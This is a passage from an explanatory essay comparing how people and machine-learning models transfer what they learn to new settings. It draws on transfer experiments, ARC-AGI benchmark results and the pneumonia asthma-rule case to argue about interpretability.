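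The researchers also trained a small neural network by meta-learning, which means training on many different tasks so that the network gets better at learning new ones. They trained it on 100,000 invented languages, each with its own words and rules, and then tested it on the language from the human experiment, which was new to it. Its parameters were fixed during the test, so it had to infer the rules from the 14 examples. Its answers were right 82.4 per cent of the time, and 77.8 per cent when they were longer than the examples. It also made some of the same kinds of mistake as people, partly because the researchers had put such mistakes into its training data at roughly the human rate.

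So a standard network can combine new words as well as people do, given the right training, but that training has limits. In a test where networks translate commands such as "walk twice" into actions, meta-learning cut errors on combinations with a newly learned verb from 99 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The network still failed every time the test required longer sequences of actions than it had practised. Lake and Baroni conclude that meta-learning works when the new task resembles the training tasks, even if the individual examples are new. A developer who samples whole hospitals likewise relies on new hospitals resembling those in the sample.

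### Practice that did not spread

In both of these experiments, people knew which examples to use. The evidence on broader transfer is older and much less favourable. Schools around 1900 claimed that their exercises improved pupils' general powers of attention and accuracy. Thorndike and Woodworth tested this claim in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901).

Six people estimated the areas of paper shapes in square centimetres. They then made 1,000 to 2,000 practice guesses on rectangles, learning the true area after each one. By the end, their average errors on the rectangles were between 0.4 and 4.0 square centimetres. On triangles, circles and irregular shapes of similar size, their errors were between 5.2 and 21.0, and two of the six did worse than before they practised. Similarly, the image networks that learned to cope with one kind of noise failed on another.

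One person improved far more than the rest on the other shapes, with average error falling from 28.0 to 5.2. During practice this person had learned to correct for a habit of guessing too low, and the correction worked whatever the shape.

A second set of experiments used printed text. After about 250 minutes of practice at marking the verbs on English pages, one participant needed 30 per cent less time and made half as many errors. Thorndike and Woodworth report that the same person still took almost as long as before to mark other parts of speech, and made 50 errors, up from 15. They proposed that practice on one task improves another only to the extent that the two share "identical elements", such as a particular eye movement or the habit of looking for the letter *s*.

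This evidence is weak by modern standards. There were few participants, the pages varied in difficulty, and Thorndike and Woodworth called the experiments rough. They also measured only how well people first did at a new task. Practice might also have helped people learn the new task faster, which is another form of transfer.

### The fortress and the tumour

Better-known evidence comes from a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that their combined strength is high only where they meet.

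Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a story with the same solution. A general wants to capture a fortress at the centre of a country. The roads leading to it are mined so that small groups can pass safely but a large force would set off the mines. The general splits the army into small groups, which march down different roads and arrive together. The researchers then counted how many students thought of converging rays, including some incomplete versions of the idea:

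| What the students had read | Students | Found the solution |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| The fortress story, with a hint to use it | 47 | 76% |
| The fortress story among three memorised stories, with a hint | 12 | 92% |
| The fortress story among three memorised stories, without a hint | 15 | 20% |
| The fortress story alone, memorised, without a hint | 17 | 41% |
| The same 17 students, after a later hint | 17 | 76% |

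The students given the hint were told only that a story might help, not how, and those who had memorised three stories were not told which one to use. The hint still raised the share who found the solution from 20 to 92 per cent. Students with the hint had recalled about 32 of the fortress story's 43 statements and those without it about 34, so forgetting can't explain the difference. Most students without the hint remembered what they needed but did not think to use it. The groups were small, but the effect has held up, and Bauernschmidt found it again at Purdue University in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

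Even with a hint, people are less likely to carry over a solution from a story when the problem in the story doesn't resemble the new one. In another version of the story, the general sends troops down all the roads to put on an impressive parade for a dictator. The troop movements are the same, but nothing has to be conquered and there are no mines. Of the students who read this version, 49 per cent found the ray solution, compared with 76 per cent of those who read the attack version.

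Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, looked for ways to make people notice the connection. Adding a statement of the general principle to a single story helped little. Reading two different stories with the same solution and describing what they had in common helped more. Students whose descriptions better captured the shared principle were more likely to solve the ray problem. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) then studied when this finding holds. Two examples that differ in everything but the principle make the principle easier to see, for much the same reason that invariant risk minimisation needs data from more than one setting.

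Critics objected that people rarely memorise stories for an experiment, and might do better with their own memories. Máximo Trench and Ricardo Minervino tested this in 2015 with popular films participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. They asked participants to argue for a course of action using an analogy. When the situation looked like a scene from the film, 70 per cent used the scene. When it shared only the underlying structure, 30 per cent did. People can therefore retrieve a memory from ordinary life by its structure alone, but superficial resemblance helps them a great deal.

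### Near and far transfer

The terms near and far transfer leave open what the distance is between. Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci set out an answer in *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?* (2002). They first separate out what a person transfers. It may be a specific procedure or a general principle, and the benefit may appear as speed, accuracy or a better choice of approach. A test may also ask people simply to carry out something they have learned, or to recognise or recall for themselves that it applies. Barnett and Ceci then list six ways in which the new context can differ from the old one. The fortress experiment scores as far on only one or two of them:

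| Dimension | Example of far transfer | From the fortress to the tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Field of knowledge | From history to biology | Far: from war to medicine |
| Place | From school to home | Near: the same laboratory |
| Time | Years later | Near: the same session |
| Purpose | From an exam to a hobby | Moderate: from a memory test to a problem |
| Social setting | From working alone to working in a group | Near: alone both times |
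| Form | From reading to building something | Near: written both times |

People can miss the connection between a story and a problem from another field even when they read the story minutes earlier. They might miss it more often when the problem comes up several years later in a different place. But people in real life may have met a principle many times, and specialists are better than beginners at recognising the underlying structure of problems in their own field.

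Chess players and musicians score above average on intelligence tests, and advocates have argued that chess and music lessons themselves make children better at mathematics or reasoning, which would be a different kind of far transfer. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined the results of many studies of such lessons and of exercises meant to improve working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. On average, children with the training did somewhat better in other subjects and on other tests, but the benefit was smaller in higher-quality studies. It was smallest in studies with an active control group, whose members did some other new activity and so had the same reason to feel motivated.

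In a 2019 review of earlier meta-analyses, Sala, Gobet and colleagues estimated the far-transfer effect of cognitive training at about zero after adjusting for placebo effects and the bias towards publishing positive results. They did find near transfer, with people who practised one memory exercise improving on similar ones. The results for music training remain in dispute, because Emmanuel Bigand and Barbara Tillmann reanalysed the data in 2022 and found a small benefit.

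These studies are less direct evidence about premise 3 than the fortress experiment, because they tested whether practice in one activity strengthens a general ability. A child can understand chess well without finding anything in it that applies to fractions. The studies do count against the idea that people transfer well because learning improves the mind as a whole.

### Knowing which knowledge applies

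Ilievski and colleagues describe three processes called generalisation. Abstraction forms a general idea from examples, extension applies it to further cases, and analogy adapts it to a different context. The participants who learned characters and made-up words did the first two well. The students with the ray problem needed an analogy. Nearly all of them could adapt the general's plan to rays once they had the hint, so their difficulty was in noticing that the plan was relevant.

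This explains why people can do so well in some of these experiments and so badly in others. People asked to name a degraded photograph, or to answer a new instruction with the examples on the screen, already know which knowledge to use, whereas those working on the tumour problem have no particular reason to think of the fortress story.

A radiologist who moves to another hospital is mostly in the first position. The machines and patients differ, but it is obvious that training in chest X-rays applies to chest X-rays. Little on Barnett and Ceci's list changes except the place. Shifts like this most often cause errors in image classifiers, and for them the psychological evidence supports the half of premise 3 that is flattering to people, although none of these experiments tested radiologists. The evidence does not support the broader view that people carry what they know into any unfamiliar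 situation.

This also affects premise 4. Suppose a hospital manager learns from an accurate account of an X-ray model that the model relies on the marker in the corner of the image. The manager still has to realise that the hospital's markers are different. Some students knew the fortress story but did not use it, which suggests that people will often miss such connections, and that a direct question ("Are your markers the same?") would help more than the account alone.

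### Whether explaining helps people transfer

If explanation helps people transfer what they learn, that is some reason to expect the same of models. In 1989, Michelene Chi and colleagues found that the students who learned most from worked examples in mechanics were those who kept explaining the steps to themselves. Good students might simply explain more, so in 1994 Chi's team asked 14 pupils to explain each sentence of a text about blood circulation, while 10 others read the text twice. The pupils who explained improved by 32 per cent on a later test and the others by 22 per cent, with the clearest advantage on questions that went beyond the text. Kiran Bisra and colleagues combined 69 such comparisons in 2018 and found an average benefit of about half a standard deviation, which is substantial for a teaching method.

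In *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization* (2010), Joseph Williams and Tania Lombrozo tested how explaining affects what people learn and apply to new cases. Participants studied pictures of eight robots from two invented categories. Body shape was easy to notice but sorted only six of the robots correctly, while foot shape was less obvious and sorted all eight. Some participants explained why each robot might belong to its category, and others described the robots, thought aloud or simply studied them. Those who explained were more likely to discover the foot rule and apply it to new robots, but they remembered fewer details of individual robots than those who described them. Williams and Lombrozo concluded that explaining pushes people to look for a pattern that covers every case.

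That push helps only if the pattern is real. In *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), Williams, Lombrozo and Bob Rehder gave people categories in which a tempting pattern fitted most examples and the exceptions had to be learned one by one. People who explained learned less well than people who thought aloud, because they kept applying the pattern to the exceptions. A shortcut without exceptions would probably fool them too. In the COVID-19 collections, someone looking for a rule that covered every case could have settled on the left–right marker.

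Pupils benefit from explaining a text while they study it because doing so changes what they learn. Post-hoc interpretability explains a model without changing it, so the closer parallel is training that includes reasons, as in the experiments of Kutasov and colleagues on Claude.

Post-hoc explanations might still change what their readers learn about the model. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) point out that experiments on such explanations tacitly leave users to do part of the explaining themselves. They recommend tasks in which people predict what a system will do or look for its errors. Such tasks could give users the benefits that Chi found, but would also expose users to the hazard that Williams and colleagues found. A user who has worked out that a model "looks for cloudy patches in the lungs" may dismiss the few images that don't fit, and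 such images may become common at the next hospital.

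## Whether the comparison is fair, and how the gap stands in 2026

The claim that people generalise better than models can mean that people are more accurate in a new setting, need less data to learn a new task, or are more reliable on easy variants of a task they can already do. A system can be strong on one of these and weak on another. For example, a network that needed a hundred times as many X-rays as a radiologist to learn a disease may still be as accurate as the radiologist at a new hospital. Another network may read difficult X-rays well but misread an easy one.

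By late 2026 the best models do as well as people on several tests designed to be unfamiliar, and they can work out a new game in fewer moves than the median person. They still train on far more text than anyone could read. There is less evidence about their reliability on easy variants, and that evidence is the least favourable to them.

### Performance and competence

A low score sometimes reflects the test more than the system being tested. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) takes a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew for speakers of a language and applies it to machines. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. For example, a native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but knows the past tense of "swim".

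Psychologists who compare different kinds of minds try to remove such obstacles before they conclude anything from a failure. Babies drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but that might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which is much better evidence of a missing ability than a failure to speak.

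Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons with machines equally careful, each with an example from image recognition:

- **Give the machine human limits.** Adversarial changes to a picture are often too small for the eye to see. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the retina in front of several networks and looked for changes that still fooled them. A cat altered in this way had visibly dog-like features, and people who saw it briefly also tended to call it a dog.
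- **Give people the machine's limits.** Some networks label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but they have to pick something from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, they agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.
- **Fit the task to each.** People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a certain point, when their accuracy collapses. Networks declined gradually on the same patches, but researchers had selected those patches for people. On patches selected for networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed too.

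The people who labelled the rebuilt ImageNet test set chose from the same list as the models, so such obstacles can't easily explain why only the models lost accuracy.

Comparisons can also be unfair because they measure machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this bias anthropofabulation in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. He observes that critics examine the machine's performance closely but hardly examine the human standard. For example, a critic might fault a model for missing an analogy, even though few students connected the fortress with the tumour.

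### Telling same from different

Firestone describes a case where failure seemed to show a real lack of competence. Kim, Ricci and Serre trained nine networks to say whether two abstract shapes in a picture were the same or different. On one version, people need about six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. The networks' visual acuity was good enough, and the only labels were "same" and "different". The task was not obviously designed for people, and ducklings can do something similar.

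The networks in that experiment started with random parameters, however, while the people had been looking at things all their lives. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, repeated the test with networks that had already learned from other pictures. They took a version of CLIP, the network pretrained on captioned images, and trained it further on 6,400 pictures of one kind of object. Then they tested it on pairs of unfamiliar objects:

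| Further training on | Squiggles | Handwritten characters | Coloured shapes | Photographed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Photographed objects | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

Networks without pretraining again did no better on squiggles than guessing, which gives 50 per cent. CLIP learned the relation from squiggles and applied it to every other kind of object, though one of the five training runs did much worse. When trained on photographs instead, it could not compare squiggles at all. Photographed objects differ in colour and texture, so a network can tell them apart without comparing their shapes, but this shortcut does not work on squiggles.

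So the failure after a million examples showed only that certain networks with no earlier experience did not learn the relation. Even with pretraining, the 6,400 examples used were about a thousand times as many as people need, though fewer might have been enough.

Ilievski and colleagues credit people's quick learning partly to lifelong experience, but that experience is hard to compare with a model's training data. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has been awake for about 315 million seconds by age 15. At one view a second, that is close to the 400 million pictures on which OpenAI trained the original CLIP. But one second of a person's day looks much like the next, so the person has seen far less variety. A person can also move around an object and pick it up, which no collection of photographs allows. Whether people learn to see from much less data therefore depends on what one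 counts. The claim clearly holds for text, because nobody reads more than a tiny fraction of what a large language model trains on.

### Sutskever's argument that people learn by a better method

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, made the strongest recent case that models lag behind in this respect. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever argued roughly as follows:

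- **A.** Models "generalize dramatically worse than people".
- **B.** For vision and movement, evolution might explain the difference, because our ancestors needed both for hundreds of millions of years.
- **C.** People also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them.
- **D.** People therefore probably have a better general method of learning, which engineers should be able to reproduce in some form.

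Sutskever illustrates A with a thought experiment about two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever asks which will have the better career, and Patel picks the second. Sutskever says models are like the first student, but more extreme, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

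The example is useful for interpreting test scores. If two students reach the same score and one needed a hundredth of the practice, that student's score is better evidence of general ability. The example is less useful for identifying causes, because the promise of the student who practised less comes from talent. Isolating the effect of training would require a comparison between identical twins, one with 100 hours of practice and the other with 10,000. Most people would probably expect the twin who practised more to do better.

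Premise A also combines different failings. Sutskever's main illustration is a model that fixes a bug by introducing a second one, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. This shows that the model is unreliable on an easy task. It doesn't show that the model is inaccurate on hard, unfamiliar ones, and later results suggest otherwise. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) recounts that by July 2026 the model GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture. This decades-old conjecture concerns networks of points and lines that stay connected when any single line is removed. It says that one can always choose closed loops in such a network that together run along every line exactly twice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's next major model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection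 of very difficult mathematics problems.

Nobody had a proof of the conjecture for the model to copy, so the result is strong evidence that models can go beyond their training examples, but it isn't evidence that they learn efficiently. The student with 10,000 hours of practice might prove new theorems too, and a mathematician reaches the research frontier after reading far less than a model has. GPT-5.6 Sol itself did so badly on a set of simple puzzle games that the result confused OpenAI's researchers.

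Premise B may overstate evolution's role. Sutskever recalls that at five he could recognise cars well enough for driving, without having seen much data. But a five-year-old who has been awake 12 hours a day has had nearly 80 million seconds of experience, so much of the skill may be learned.

Premise C is open to a different objection. Mathematics is recent, but people may learn it with much older abilities, such as language and a sense of number and space. Programming draws on planning and on giving instructions. If so, evolution indirectly prepared people for both subjects. People who learn to program in a few months have also usually had a decade or more of schooling.

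Even if A, B and C are all true, D doesn't follow, because earlier learning can make later learning fast, as it did for the network that Lake and Baroni trained on invented languages. People might likewise learn fast because of what they already know. Sutskever also allows that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, in which case people's advantage would lie partly in the brain's hardware. His argument makes it reasonable to look for better learning methods, since people show that quick and robust learning is possible, but it doesn't establish that a better method explains their advantage over models.

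### Whether CLIP had already seen the new setting

A model that does well on unfamiliar-looking data may have been trained on similar data. CLIP became known for recognising objects in drawings and paintings, a task on which networks trained on ImageNet photographs had done poorly. But CLIP's training images came from the web, which is full of drawings and paintings.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, first checked for close matches. They took some 200 million web images plus the ImageNet training photographs, and removed the 8.3 million images that were more similar to a test sketch than any ImageNet photograph was. A CLIP model trained on the rest identified 44.8 per cent of the sketches, down from 50.2. An ordinary ImageNet model that did equally well on photographs would have identified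 about 14 per cent. So near-copies of the test images explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

The researchers had removed sketches of dogs that resembled a test sketch of a dog, but sketches of other animals remained. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), they went further and tried to remove the whole style. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as photographs, renditions (drawings, paintings and the like) or unclear cases, and used most of them to train a classifier that sorted the rest. Then they trained CLIP models from scratch on equally large sets of 57 million images and tested them on cleaned collections:

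| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images, about 8 to 14% renditions | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

When models were trained without renditions, their accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while their accuracy on photographs hardly changed. This proportional drop was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs alone would probably not close the gap. Some learning carried over from photographs, since models that had seen more of them needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

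Both studies tested a fairly small version of CLIP, but their results are a reason for caution about any model trained on most of the web. When such a model does well in a supposedly new setting, its training data often included similar examples, and people outside the company usually can't check. This doesn't matter to a buyer whose data resemble something on the web, but it does matter to a hospital with a new type of scanner, because no images from that scanner are online yet.

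Almost everyone who can recognise a sketch of a dog grew up with picture books, so a strictly fair comparison with the photographs-only model would need adults who had never seen a drawing.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence and the ARC puzzles

François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed a way to take preparation into account in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet argues that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because a developer can buy skill with enough data or built-in knowledge. The definition instead measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In outline, it averages the following ratio over many tasks:

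$$\frac{\text{difficulty of generalising to the task}}{\text{prior knowledge}+\text{experience}}$$

If both of Sutskever's students start with the same prior knowledge, the one with 100 hours of practice has a far higher ratio. Whatever a person inherits through evolution also belongs in the denominator. Nobody can calculate the ratio for a person or a large model, because nobody knows how to measure everything either brings to a task.

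Chollet's ARC puzzles are a practical substitute. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a rule, such as filling every closed shape with red, turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic notions such as objects and counting, and each has its own rule, so memorising other puzzles should help little.

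Models have improved on them quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs a yearly contest for systems that work without internet access. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91 per cent in 2026.

The foundation designs each version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025* technical report, 2026). A low score at launch therefore shows that the designers found a weakness in the models, but it doesn't measure how far models lag behind people on tasks in general. A test made of problems that people find hard would similarly give an unfair picture of people's abilities.

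### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. *Schema* (2026), a study of an agent that plays these games, describes the format. Each game takes place on a 64 by 64 grid, and the player is not told the rules or the goal. Later levels combine what the player discovered in earlier ones. There are 25 public games for practice, 55 that the foundation uses to evaluate models, and another 55 for its contest.

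The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a baseline set by people playing for the first time. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) squares this ratio and limits the score for a level to 115 per cent. If *h* is the human number of actions and *a* is the model's, the score for a completed level is

$$s=\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

Suppose the human baseline for a level is 20 actions. A model that also takes 20 gets 100 per cent, one that takes 40 gets 25 per cent, and one that takes 200 gets 1 per cent. A level the model doesn't complete scores zero, and later levels count for more. A low score can therefore come from failing most levels or from completing them inefficiently.

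People could solve every game when the foundation tested them, though that doesn't mean each person solved all of them. Frontier models scored under 1 per cent in March 2026. Their scores then rose within months, by amounts that depended on the setup, the software that passes information between the model and the game:

| Model | Date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models at launch | March 2026 | under 1% | – |
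| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted setup also keeps the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. OpenAI had found in July that these two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. They also let it complete all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

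Both the model and the setup contributed to the near-perfect result, although Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the setup. The adapted setup lets the model remember its own thinking, as a human player does without trying, but gives it no information about the games. By Firestone's standard, removing that memory hinders performance, so the adapted score is the fairer measure of what the model can do. The model clearly matters too, since the best score with the standard setup rose from under 1 per cent to 70.3 per cent in eight months.

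The standard score still measures something useful. A person who kept forgetting what they were doing would have to write good notes, and choosing what to write is a skill. GPT-6 Astra's standard score rose from 38.6 to 62.7 per cent when it used more reasoning per move, while its adapted score was above 98 per cent at the same levels of effort. Perhaps the model used the extra reasoning to recover what it had lost. It makes sense for buyers to test the model in the software that will run it.

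On these games, the best models have caught up with people in one kind of learning efficiency. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. Strong results are not limited to one company's largest model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open model that scored 75.6 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard, running on a single graphics processor. The system tries out short series of actions and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and those it has ruled out. It does not train its parameters on the test games, so it keeps what it learns about a game only in those files and its working context.

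But the score counts only actions within the game. It leaves out the reasoning between actions, which for GPT-6 Astra cost about $340 a game in the adapted setup. It also leaves out what the model learned beforehand, which is the larger part of the denominator in Chollet's ratio. Developers can practise on the public games and invent similar ones. So the 2026 results show that a heavily prepared model can learn a new game in as few actions as a person, but they are not evidence for or against Sutskever's claim about total learning efficiency.

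### Easy variants and wrong rules

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, called Astra's ability to build models of the games impressive but wrote that the key question was how robust it is. A high average score doesn't show how robust the ability is, even when the test cases are new.

Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a small network of the same general design as ChatGPT on the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. The training data was a million solved puzzles, each starting from a random arrangement. The network failed on only two of 3,000 new random puzzles. But when Bhatia gave it a puzzle one move from being solved, it made several wrong moves, the first with over 97 per cent confidence, and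 failed to solve it.

Only about one random arrangement in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training puzzles would probably include none. The network made the correct final move in almost every test puzzle, always after a long series of moves, but it could not make the same move when a puzzle started one move from solved. A person who could solve the hard puzzles would find that one trivial. The held-out score of 99.9 per cent was accurate for random puzzles but did not reveal this failure.

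Bhatia's network is tiny and was trained only on this puzzle, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often frontier models fail in the same way. Their broad pretraining covers many easy cases as well as hard ones. The experiment does show that an easy case can be unfamiliar to a model, and that a tester who samples only typical cases will miss failures on easy ones.

In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues looked for a related weakness using ConceptARC, a set of mostly simple ARC-style puzzles grouped around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom". They asked models for each answer and the rule behind it, and compared the rules with ones that people had given.

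Suppose the intended rule is to keep the topmost object, and that object also has the highest colour number in every example. A model could then get the right answer by keeping the object with the highest number, but it would fail if the colours changed. When the models received the grids as text, the best of them matched people's accuracy, but their stated rules relied on such surface features more often than people's did and captured the intended concept much less often. Accuracy alone therefore made them look better at abstraction than they were.

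When the grids were presented as images, accuracy instead understated how well the models identified the intended concepts. The models got far fewer answers right, but a substantial share of their rules still described the intended concept. They often could not apply a rule they had stated correctly, which is Firestone's competence without performance.

These models date from 2025, and the figures may not hold for their successors. The rules they stated are also post-hoc explanations, which may not reflect how they reached their answers. A model may have stated a wrong rule without using it, or may state the right rule and still fail when the colours change.

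## What it would mean for an interpretable model to be transferable

Premise 4 holds that understanding a model would help with transfer. It contains the two hopes already described, here called claims A and B, and a third:

- Claim A: interpretable models transfer better than opaque ones.
- Claim B: an interpretation lets people foresee where a model will fail.
- Claim C: an interpretation lets people repair the model.

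If claim C is true, the developer of the basketball classifier can remove the colour rule as well as warn the greengrocer about it.

Claim A could be true even if nobody ever looked at the model. Claim B could be true even if readable models transferred worse on average, because buyers would know which ones to turn down. Claim C requires more than claim B, since someone who knows that part of a model is wrong may not know what to replace it with.

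Researchers also use "transfer" in two other senses, both about carrying over explanations. These have little to do with premise 4, which is about whether the model still performs well on new data. In the first sense, researchers carry interpretability tools or findings from one model to another. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, moved read-outs of correctness and sentiment between language models, and Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks when researchers who find a mechanism in one model can expect it in others. In the second sense, users carry their understanding of one system over to another. In experiments by Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), reported in *Transferable XAI*, people who had learned how one system rates the risk of heart disease then learned how a related system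 for diabetes differs.

### Whether a transferable model has to be explainable

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reviewed about 400 works and found that transferability was the second most common reason for wanting explainable models. Their definition mixes several ideas. They say that explanations may make it easier to find the limits within which a model works (claim B), and that understanding a model may help a user apply the same knowledge to another problem. They also say that transferability should be one of the properties of an explainable model, which comes close to claim A, but they add that not every transferable model counts as explainable.

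The last point is surely right. The larger image network that D'Amour and colleagues tested was twice as accurate on ObjectNet as ResNet-50, but it was no easier to interpret. The idea that an explainable model should also be transferable is much more doubtful, as a well-known medical case shows. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also write that transferability is the main reason for splitting data into training and test sets, but by premise 1, a random split doesn't test how a model performs in new settings.

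### Three kinds of transparency

Whether an interpretable model is one that transfers depends partly on what "interpretable" means. Lipton divides transparency into three kinds.

Simulatability means that a person could work through the whole model by hand in a reasonable time. It depends on a model's size more than its type, so a small neural network can be easier to follow than a list of thousands of rules. A single prediction can also be simulatable when the whole model is not. A decision tree with 20 yes-or-no questions for each patient may have over a million end points, which is too many for anyone to keep in mind, but anyone can follow the path for one patient.

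Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation makes sense on its own, which excludes models with anonymous or heavily processed inputs. In a decision tree, for example, one branch might stand for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. Even a meaningful part can be easy to misread. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. People at high risk are more likely to get vaccinated, so without those inputs the vaccine can look harmful.

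Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a single solution, even on data that nobody has collected yet. Lipton notes that deep networks have no such guarantee.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat these kinds of transparency as nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That doesn't fit Lipton's account. A network with three hidden units is simulatable because it is small enough to work through by hand, but it may not be algorithmically transparent, because its training may have no guarantee of finding the best solution.

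The difference matters for transfer. Suppose a lender has a formula with five inputs, labelled only *x*₁ to *x*₅. The lender can calculate any future applicant's score but can't tell which inputs applicants might learn to manipulate. Identifying those inputs requires decomposability, which connects the parts of the model to things the lender knows about the world. Algorithmic transparency instead helps a hospital judge whether training will behave predictably when repeated on its own data.

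None of the three kinds is necessary for transfer, since people have none of them and a radiologist can still start work at another hospital. A system may transfer well because it contains a lot of knowledge about its subject, whether or not anyone can identify that knowledge.

### How the asthma rule came to light

The pneumonia model in Lipton's passage on transferability shows that interpretability is not sufficient either. Caruana, Lou and colleagues tell its history in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the mid-1990s, a project involving several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one of the project's datasets, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

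The project also trained a program that expressed what it learned as rules. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the program produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The researchers asked the project's doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. The doctors regarded asthma as a serious risk for someone with pneumonia, so hospitals usually admitted such patients at once, often straight to intensive care. People with asthma probably also watched their breathing more closely and sought help sooner.

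Nobody saw the asthma rule in the neural network, but the researchers inferred that it must have learned the pattern too, since it had trained on the same data and was more accurate than the rules. They could have retrained the network without the asthma patients or without that input, but they didn't, because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received especially intensive care. They chose logistic regression for the project's next stage because, although it had also learned the pattern, anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

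Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the project's other dataset, which had 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. They trained a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M. If *p* is the patient's probability of dying, the model is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=b+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\neq j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here *b* is a baseline, each $f_j$ is a curve for one input, and each $f_{ij}$ is a heat map for a pair of inputs. A reader can look at all 56 terms one at a time.

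| Model | How the asthma pattern showed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s rule learner | As a written rule | – |
| Logistic regression | As a weight that lowered the risk | 0.843 |
| GA2M | As a graph that lowered the risk | 0.858 |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | Not visible | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | Not visible | 0.849 |
| 1990s neural network | Inferred by the researchers | About 0.86 |

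The GA2M lost little or no accuracy here by being readable. But the scores come from held-out patients who had received the usual care, so they don't show which model would be best at deciding who gets that care.

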